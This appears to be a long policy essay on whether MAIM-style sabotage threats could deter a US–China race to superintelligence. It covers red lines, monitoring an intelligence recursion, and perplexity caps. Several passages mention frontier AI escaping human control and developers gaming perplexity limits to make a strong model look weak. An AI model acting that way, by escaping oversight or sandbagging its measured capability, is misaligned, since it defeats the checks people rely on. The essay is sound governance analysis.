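Early in 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports on official thinking in China, experts there saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. They did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

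Some later Chinese writing fits that description. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister magazine of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, published a set of essays titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"). In it, Yang Jianlei called AI a tool of production and warned that myths about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang also wrote that the world's attention was shifting from the size of models to their use in industry, where China is strong. Three months later Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), wrote that the gap with the United States at the frontier kept narrowing, citing among other examples Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had come fourth out of 189 in an independent ranking. If China's government also thinks it is catching up, it has little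 reason to fear sudden defeat.

*Qiushi* itself published a darker view in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

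The same post gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI down. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Chinese labs do discuss AI that improves itself, and Zhipu, a leading lab, wants its next model to train itself entirely. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

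A rival might sabotage a state's AI project because it fears that the state will lose control of superintelligence, or that the state will use it to defeat the rival. Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay discusses only the first fear, and treats loss of control as a danger that crosses borders and that no country can manage alone. It recommends cooperation, starting with uncontroversial work such as disaster relief and climate warnings. It also criticizes countries that put their own security above everyone else's, a criticism that would apply to a state that commits sabotage.

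Public essays are poor evidence about what intelligence services think. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spies and military hackers need little provocation to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, because that is their job even in quiet times. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They may be right about the analysts, but a threat that deters has to come from leaders, and in the published record so far, Chinese leaders have expressed more worry about AI in general than about an American monopoly on it.

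In his review for IAPS, Delaney also writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might watch an American project closely and still not understand what it was seeing.

### A lopsided standoff

The word "mutual" suggests that each side has a project worth sabotaging. Both countries do, but on very different scales. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to measure Horinger's rooftop cooling equipment and estimate how much power its computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to work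 out which chips were probably there.

They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in the United States. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found two other Chinese data centers that might match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

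The gap is even wider in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference with smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reported that the US government and American laboratories moved in November to block both practices, along with the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models. He estimated the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine.

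These numbers weaken the argument that China could keep up by stealing models. The speed of a recursion depends on how many copies of an AI and how many experiments a state can run. Delaney acknowledges in his review for IAPS that China might not be competitive even with the same models as the United States.

They also make the bargain uneven, because Washington would give up more than Beijing. China's threat would target a country with a real chance of winning the race alone, whereas an American threat would mostly deter China from something it is not well placed to do. Wildeford and Delaney think Washington may not want to abandon a possible bid for dominance. American politicians could also portray any settlement as giving in to blackmail.

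A threat can deter without being mutual. Delaney points out in the IAPS review that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. But Russia could not offer much restraint in return, so Washington would see its threat as a demand that only the United States stop.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Even a frightened and capable rival might fail to deter anyone. In his critique for MIRI, Abecassis draws on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence to list seven conditions that a threat must meet:

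1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it is capable of carrying out the threat.
5. The other side believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

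Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is red lines, which conditions 1 to 3 cover. He also doubts condition 4, because he expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it. That doubt also applies to condition 6, because a threat of sabotage is less useful to the state making it if people expect the sabotage to only partly work.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

A saboteur has to consider how its victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Using missiles would be even more dangerous because, as Delaney notes in the IAPS review, China does not seem able to fire a long-range missile at the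 United States that Americans would know was not nuclear.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American warning to argue that a vague threat can deter. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid with one. The inference is reasonable, but it also counts against MAIM, because the escalation ladder includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centers. A government that is afraid to attack the American grid would presumably hesitate to attack those plants.

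A racing state could exploit this hesitation. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their essay called this "effective hardening" and accepted that it was plausible, though destabilizing. Such a commitment would cost far less than putting a data center inside a mountain. But it would not protect the whole project, because few people would believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run. The threat of retaliation is most convincing against missile strikes and large cyberattacks. A rival would therefore be most willing to carry out quiet attacks, which are also the easiest to recover from.

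But Delaney expects China to take large risks to preserve its sovereignty, and China would have little reason to trust American promises, because nothing could bind the United States once it was dominant. He considers training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

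He also distinguishes a state that would almost certainly win any confrontation from one that could win while losing almost nothing. The United States might be almost certain to win and still prefer to leave China alone, since a confrontation would take resources away from a booming economy and might destroy some American cities if a few Chinese warheads survived. If Chinese leaders believed that, they would have less reason to gamble on sabotage.

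Governments and companies regard AI training as normal business. Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to hold, states would have to start treating frontier training runs or large data centers as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift once security officials understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that an attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defense.

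The problem with this answer is that a country may not see itself as making a bid for dominance. If most frontier companies plan a recursion, and a recursion is a bid for dominance, then a country could commit an act of war through the plans of private firms, without any decision by its government. Its leaders would see an attack on those firms as aggression and respond to it as such. The saboteur might persuade its own public, and perhaps its allies, that it acted in self-defense, but the country it attacked would be much harder to convince.

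### An illustrative calculation

Condition 6 compares the cost of the threat with the gain from racing. A simple example with invented numbers shows how demanding the comparison is. Suppose a government values sole superintelligence at 100, a project wrecked by sabotage at −10, and mutual restraint at 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is worth on average

100(1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 100 − 110*s*.

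Racing is worse than restraint only if this is below zero, so *s* must exceed 100/110, or about 91%. The prize is ten times the loss, so a racer breaks even with ten failures for each success.

Suppose the government also fears that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that its rival will cheat and win, an outcome it values at −100. Restraint is then worth −20. Racing is worth −10 even if sabotage is certain to succeed, so no success rate is high enough to deter it. With these values, sabotage alone cannot deter a government that puts this risk above 10%.

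That result assumes that a state whose project fails ends up at −10 with no further losses, which makes sense if a state that races also sabotages its rival, so that neither wins. If a state whose project failed still faced the same 20% chance of defeat, a wrecked project would be worth −30, and sabotage would deter if it succeeded more than 92% of the time.

Fear of losing control, by contrast, lowers the success rate that sabotage needs to deter a race. Suppose leaders think there is a 30% chance that a finished superintelligence would escape their control, and they also value that outcome at −100. A finished project is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. With no fear of cheating, sabotage has to succeed only 80% of the time. If they think the chance of losing control is 50%, a finished project is worth nothing on average, and any prospect of sabotage is enough to persuade them not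 to race.

| What the racing government believes | How often sabotage must succeed to deter it |
|---|---|
| No risk of cheating, no risk of losing control | More than 91% |
| 5% risk that the rival cheats and wins | More than 95% |
| 20% risk that the rival cheats and wins | No rate is enough |
| The same 20% risk, which remains after a failed race | More than 92% |
| 30% risk of losing control, no cheating | More than 80% |
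| 50% risk of losing control, no cheating | Any chance of success |

Real leaders do not assign numbers like these, and different values would move every threshold, but the pattern would survive most changes. A modest rise in sabotage's success rate often matters less than what leaders believe about their rival's honesty and their own ability to control the AI. Fear of losing control can make leaders less willing to race and their rival less tempted to cheat. The *Qiushi* essay may matter more for this reason than for any threat it implies. If leaders in both countries came to share Qing Yuan's worry, they would need much less deterring. The effect disappears, however, if each government thinks that only the other side's AI would escape control.

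### From denial to punishment

The example generously assumes that a successful attack ends the project. Abecassis expects only delay, which he considers too small a penalty to deter a state when the prize may be world dominance. Suppose the racer loses 10 from the damage but still has an even chance of finishing first later. Racing is then worth 50 − 10, or 40, even if the saboteur is certain to do that much damage, so no amount of practice at this kind of sabotage will deter the racer.

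The state making the threat then has to threaten some additional harm. Abecassis expects it to threaten assets unrelated to AI, or general hostilities, and so to move from denial toward punishment. He thinks this would be worse, because strategists usually consider denial, when credible, more stable than punishment and less likely to provoke escalation.

The punishment might have to be severe. In the version of the example with a 20% risk of cheating, if sabotage wrecks the project half the time, racing is worth 45 and restraint −20. To deter racing, the punishment must therefore lower the racer's payoff by more than 65. If a state that has superintelligence can't be punished, the punishment applies only when the sabotage has worked, so the threshold doubles to 130, which is worse on this scale than losing to the rival.

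Rehman and colleagues argue that a government loses its AI program whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so halting is about as bad as being sabotaged. In the example, this makes a wrecked project worth 0 instead of −10. A state then risks nothing extra by racing, so racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

This objection is strong against a threat to shut down all frontier AI, but weaker against the threat that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, which concerns destabilizing projects. A state that gave up a recursion could keep its data centers, its ordinary models and the income from both, and would lose at least some of these in an attack. That gives it a reason to obey. The strength of that reason depends on whether the saboteur can hit the recursion without wrecking everything around it, and on whether the state believes that obeying would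 keep it safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply differently, arguing that threats would do more than drain the resources of a state determined to race. If rivals tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, that state has a reason to choose safer ones. If it protects its project and refuses all negotiation, its rivals learn how hostile it is and can justify sterner measures. They also do not believe that any state would in practice press on at all costs if it expected this response.

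Steering a racer toward human-led research would help anyone worried about loss of control, because people would stay involved in designing each generation of AI. It would do less for a rival that fears a strategic monopoly, since the racer may still gain one later. The reply also counts a slower, more careful race as a success. Such a race is better than a reckless one, but the threat would still have failed to persuade the state not to race.

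Condition 7, that leaders respond to costs and benefits, could work for or against MAIM. Abecassis points out that governments often avoid risks even when the average result favors taking them. If sabotage succeeded 85% of the time in the simplest version of the example, racing would still be worth 6.5 on average, but cautious leaders might refuse a plan so likely to fail. But fear of subjugation could make leaders bolder than usual. A government might also let private firms, which do most of the work, carry on because it fears that stepping in would spoil its chances of winning. It would then be racing without having chosen to, so a threat would have no decision to influence.

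### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including a clear signal of attack, retaliation that is almost certain to get through, and leaders on both sides who understand all this. They find that most of the seven are missing or doubtful in MAIM.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
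| When it acts | After an attack | Before the project finishes |
| What prompts it to act | Incoming missiles | A judgment that a rival's AI is becoming dangerous |
| What preserves the threat | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay open to attack |
| Likelihood that it works | Very high | Uncertain |
| Risk that the technology acts on its own | Very low | Plausible for advanced AI |

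Mazarr thinks the analogy gets MAD backward. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could still strike back. MAIM instead makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD but deny that the difference matters. They compare MAIM to the case of Iran, where the aim was prevention, so they argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation. They say it doesn't depend on attribution (proving who carried out an attack) either, since a government that expects sabotage can be deterred from racing without knowing who would do it. They add that MAD has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions.

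They are right that some of the criticism does not apply to MAIM. Part of what Wildeford and Delaney say about attribution concerns attacks that AI systems might carry out, such as an autonomous swarm with no clear operator, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. Anonymity can even make a threat of sabotage more believable, because a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has less to fear from retaliation.

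But anonymous sabotage makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival realizes it was attacked and has a good idea who did it and why. If its engineers blame a failed training run on a software fault, the rival won't know it has been warned. With only two leading AI powers, the victim might well guess who was responsible, but then the saboteur loses its protection from retaliation. A state would therefore have trouble using the same attack both to delay a rival covertly and to warn it.

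MAIM may not need the saboteur to retaliate, but the victim still can, and the saboteur's leaders will think about that before they act. MAD relies on fear of retaliation to discourage the first attack, but under MAIM that fear discourages the sabotage and so weakens the threat that is supposed to stop the race.

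## Could a state tell when its rival had crossed the line?

Both the government threatening sabotage and the government it threatens need to know what would trigger it. Hendrycks has named one red line that might serve both. In a post on X, quoted in Abecassis's critique for MIRI, he gave the example of an intelligence recursion, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

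A recursion is a sensible place to look for a line because it could bring about both of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, so a state could keep using AI to write code and plan experiments without provoking anyone.

A country could own a model able to run a recursion without crossing the line, as long as it never used the model that way. A rival would therefore have to find out what the model was doing as well as how capable it was.

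### A short step from permitted work

Abecassis doubts that a line drawn at recursion meets his first three conditions. A rival must be unable to bypass the red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly.

One reason is what Abecassis calls the "breakout" distance, a term from nuclear policy for the gap between permitted activity and a weapon. Here the permitted activity is autonomous software development, and the equivalent of the weapon is a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Both could use the same models, chips and buildings. A developer that already ran thousands of coding agents might need to do little more than assign them research and stop requiring people to approve it. Abecassis points out that a rival that waits to act until automated researchers are at work has almost no margin for error.

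A state could also approach the line gradually. Strategists call this salami slicing, and it is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can take a series of steps that are each too small to justify a war. Each new AI model speeds up AI researchers a little more, so a rival may never be able to name the day the line was crossed. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China should draw the line if the United States moves toward superintelligence gradually. The word "fully" in Hendrycks's example makes slicing easier, because a laboratory could keep a few employees to sign off on experiments they barely read and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

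Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to run a recursion, would give more warning but would also forbid a good deal of ordinary commercial progress, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone. Frontier models improve broadly, so a developer that only wants a better programmer will probably get a better AI researcher too.

A model can also become more capable after its initial training. Developers can extend its abilities with further training, or with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Abecassis notes that even the developers cannot fully foresee these gains, or predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software. A model that was harmless when a rival assessed it in the spring might be able to automate research by the autumn. The rival would have to detect this change from abroad, partly by interpreting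 conversations between foreign engineers who are themselves guessing.

### What an outsider can see

Jason Ross Arnold sets out four further difficulties in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold is friendly to MAIM, but he thinks it could work only if states became much better at watching each other.

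Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers and measure computing power. Arnold thinks these are poor proxies for progress toward superintelligence, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company built it with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required, and credited this partly to its algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

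Hendrycks and colleagues have some evidence for counting chips, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation doesn't rule out a hidden algorithmic lead, because computing power can predict performance well across models of vastly different sizes and still fail to show which of two well-equipped rivals has the better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 is also an imperfect example of a hidden advance, since it helped a follower catch up and the world learned of it because DeepSeek published it. It shows that analysts can misjudge a rival's efficiency, which is a smaller failure than overlooking an intelligence recursion.

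Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. A spy agency could not collect evidence in that time, nor could a cabinet debate it.

A rival would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in America developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. He thinks monitoring is easier for China for now, because security at Western laboratories is poor and open societies are easier to spy on. American agencies learn something from the models that Chinese companies release openly, but would find it harder to get people inside those companies. The problem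 is probably smaller than the number of laboratories suggests, since few of them own enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock. A rival could start with the largest data centers, but it would still have to learn what the chips were doing, and satellite images may not show whether they are running AI researchers or chatbots.

Finally, the spying could itself make matters worse. Botched espionage nearly led to dangerous escalation several times during the Cold War. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the rival's work too, and a state that discovers the agent can't tell which was the aim. Arnold also expects states to spread false information to look further behind than they are. MAIM would encourage this, because a project that seems unimpressive is less likely to be sabotaged. Wildeford and Delaney list deliberate concealment among the ways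 the United States could resist MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and if states would attack each other's projects anyway, some agreed structure is better than none. But the reply is a weaker defense of the recommendation that governments prepare and announce such attacks. In an ordinary race, a country that misjudges its rival may waste money or fall behind. If it has promised to sabotage a recursion, the same mistake may lead it to bomb a data center that was doing nothing unusual.

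### False alarms and missed alarms

Arnold describes both kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose an intelligence service assesses a rival every month, and a recursion is really under way in 2% of months. When there is a recursion, the service raises the alarm 90% of the time. When there is none, it raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Over 1,000 months, the results would on average be:

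| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion under way | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No recursion | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, or about 16%. The service is right 90% of the time whether or not a recursion is under way, but most of its alarms are false because months without a recursion are so much more common. Silence is quite reassuring, since a recursion is under way in only 2 of the 884 months without an alarm.

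The service could act on fewer false alarms by waiting for three monthly alarms in a row. Suppose its errors are independent from month to month, the chance of a recursion was 2% at the start, and a recursion, once begun, would last all three months. Three alarms would then raise that chance to about 94%. But a real recursion would set off all three only 73% of the time, so the service would fail to act promptly on more than a quarter of real recursions. Waiting would also give the rival three months to continue. If the recursion made research ten times as fast, the rival would do 30 months' worth of work at the old pace in that time.

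Better intelligence would help more than patience. If the service cut its false alarms from 10% to 1% and still caught 90% of recursions, about 65% of its first alarms would be true. The share of true alarms also rises as recursions become more likely. If a recursion were under way in 20% of months, 69% of alarms would be true even at the original error rates. A government might therefore be right to distrust such alarms in 2025 but take them seriously a few years later.

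In practice an agency's mistakes are rarely independent. If a rival planted false documents, or analysts misunderstood the purpose of a new building, the analysts could repeat the same error every month and grow more confident each time. A government might also act on a single alarm that it knew was probably false, if it feared missing a recursion much more than attacking by mistake.

### Inspections obtained by threats

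Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so states would not have to rely on spies alone.

Abecassis calls it circular to seek inspections by threatening an attack. A state's threat to attack if its rival crosses the red line is believable only if the state can tell when the rival has crossed it. If the state cannot tell without inspections, it needs them before it can make a believable threat.

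Abecassis sees a way around this problem, though he does not much like it. A state could demand inspections by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centers or assets outside the AI industry. It would then need to know only whether the rival had let the inspectors in, not whether it had started a recursion. Abecassis thinks such coercion would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it, as they resist other blackmail. Anything they disclosed under this pressure would also need careful checking.

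The problem is less circular than he suggests, because espionage would provide enough evidence to demand inspections, and inspections would provide enough to decide about sabotage. A state could reasonably ask to see inside a data center because of an alarm that is 16% likely to be true, even though that would be a poor reason to bomb it. If the rival refused, that would be further evidence, though weak, since a country with trade secrets to protect might refuse too. The state could then increase the pressure gradually as its suspicion grew.

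This works only if the demand has some force at the start. A rival that knows the evidence is weak will also know that an attack is unlikely, and can refuse. The circularity is therefore worst early in the standoff. It would ease if a country with nothing to hide volunteered for inspection to avoid being attacked by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for something like this. They think governments will be slow to set up verification without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage could provide one.

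### Time, ambiguity and dialogue

On speed, they answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis had noted that others think a recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. If superintelligence took two years of recursion, a government could spend three months checking an alarm and still have most of the time left, but if it took four months, the same check would use up most of the time in which sabotage could do any good.

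Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence requires a precise red line. They say it works by shaping how a rival perceives its risks, which a state can do through precise lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing communication. Besides the vague American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, they cite laws, which often rely on words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Tax law is one of the few areas that mostly avoids such words, and they consider it especially fragile. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

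There is a good case for ambiguity. A precise line encourages a rival to go right up to it, or to find a version of the forbidden activity that the wording does not cover, such as a laboratory whose employees sign off on everything. A vaguer threat may keep a cautious government further away.

However, these comparisons are less favorable than they look. The United States is vague about how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would know if the power grid had gone down. With a recursion, a rival may be unsure both where the limit is and what has happened. A court that applies a word like "reasonable" hears evidence from both sides after the event, and later judges can follow its decision. Under MAIM, the frightened rival would have to investigate and judge the case itself, before the event it feared. Ambiguity also makes a state less sure that it will be safe if it holds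 back.

Dialogue could narrow the uncertainty. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states refine their red lines through official talks, unofficial meetings between experts (Track II diplomacy) and confidence-building measures such as advance notice of worrying activities. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine governments explaining in increasing detail how they would respond to particular developments. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the same channels and inspections could help states commit to an earlier one. This is their best answer to Abecassis's point about breakout, though it means the line Hendrycks named may have to move. An earlier line would also restrict more of what companies already do.

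If all this fails, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on early sabotage as a warning, but a state acting on a false alarm would sabotage a rival that had not crossed the line. In the example above, a state that responded to every alarm would make this mistake most of the time. The rival would learn that ordinary AI research brings attacks, and might conclude that it had nothing to lose by starting a recursion.

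### Automated research in 2026

When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", automated AI research was mostly still to come. By late 2026 there was enough of it to test how well an observer could tell where a real developer stood relative to the line.

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimated that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

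Anthropic was not running a recursion by Hendrycks's definition, because people still led about three-quarters of the work and supervised the rest. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a good example of salami slicing, even if nobody intended it. It is hard to name the week in which a foreign government should have objected, or the figure that would justify sabotage later, since people might still choose all the important questions at 90% and might still be supervising at 100%.

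A foreign government would also have had trouble finding this out for itself. Anthropic's earlier piece *When AI builds itself* said that public tests show a lot about what models can do, but that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that such evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

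METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on the performance of released and unreleased models, on training compute and on staffing, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analyzed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

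The low end of this range is barely an acceleration, and the high end is nearly a tripling. Even with its host's cooperation, METR could not narrow the range much further. But the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. This supports Arnold's doubts about proxies better than DeepSeek-R1 does, because a foreign analyst who tracked only Anthropic's chips and data centers would have missed most of the change.

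The public cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. States would face the same difficulty under MAIM, because the details that would let a rival judge how close a project was to a recursion might also help the rival start its own.

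A spy agency might try to steal the evidence Anthropic redacted, and could well succeed if laboratory security is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. But the agency would then have to interpret it. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what the evidence meant overall.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. Earlier in the year, models had reached the top of the scale on most tests of their autonomy, and the company's judgment of this risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. After Anthropic published another risk report in August, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's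 Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the required acceleration from its current models. It is prudent for a company to add safeguards based on expectations, because adding them early does little harm. A rival government that used the same rule to decide on sabotage would be attacking on the basis of a forecast, before the required acceleration had been observed.

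These difficulties count for less against Hendrycks's line than they first seem to. METR was trying to measure a doubling, while the paper's example of a recursion is a tenfold speed-up. Thousands of AIs working on research would also need a great many chips that might otherwise serve paying customers. People inside the company would know, and some would talk. A competent spy agency could well detect a large recursion that lasted for months. But the 2026 evidence mostly concerns the approach to the line, which a rival would have to watch to get any warning. Even a cooperative developer and an expert guest had difficulty saying how fast research was moving at that stage.

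### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, to make limits on AI easier to measure. He published OpenAI's figures as a start, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, then

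loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, while a better model that always gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before the later stages that turn it into an assistant or agent.

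Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. These companies' promises would have no threat of sabotage behind them, but governments could in principle use the same limits as red lines. Such a red line would be much more precise than "fully automated AI research", and it would come earlier, since a developer has to pretrain a model before the model can take over any research.

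Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss figures in return in the same article. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, and developers could easily game it. A limit on it would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems.

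Loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as OpenAI's history shows. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A rival monitoring a perplexity limit during those years would have seen almost no change. This supports Abecassis's objection about gains after training.

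Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue despite a cap. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each base model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicted text, on text too recent to have been in its training data. He then fitted a line that predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so models with no improvement in perplexity would have advanced about 52% as fast.

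If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That might give safety researchers welcome time, but a state could respect the red line and still move toward a recursion at half speed, so the line would not reassure its rival for long. Kaplan's third point makes the problem worse, because a cap would shift effort from pretraining to the kind of training that teaches models to do research.

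Ivanov also shows how easy cheating could be. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable otherwise. An inspector would catch such a crude trick, but developers might find subtler ways to make a strong model look weak. Scores are hard to compare even when developers report them honestly, because, as Mowshowitz notes, laboratories divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. Researchers can correct for the differences in tokens, as Ivanov did.

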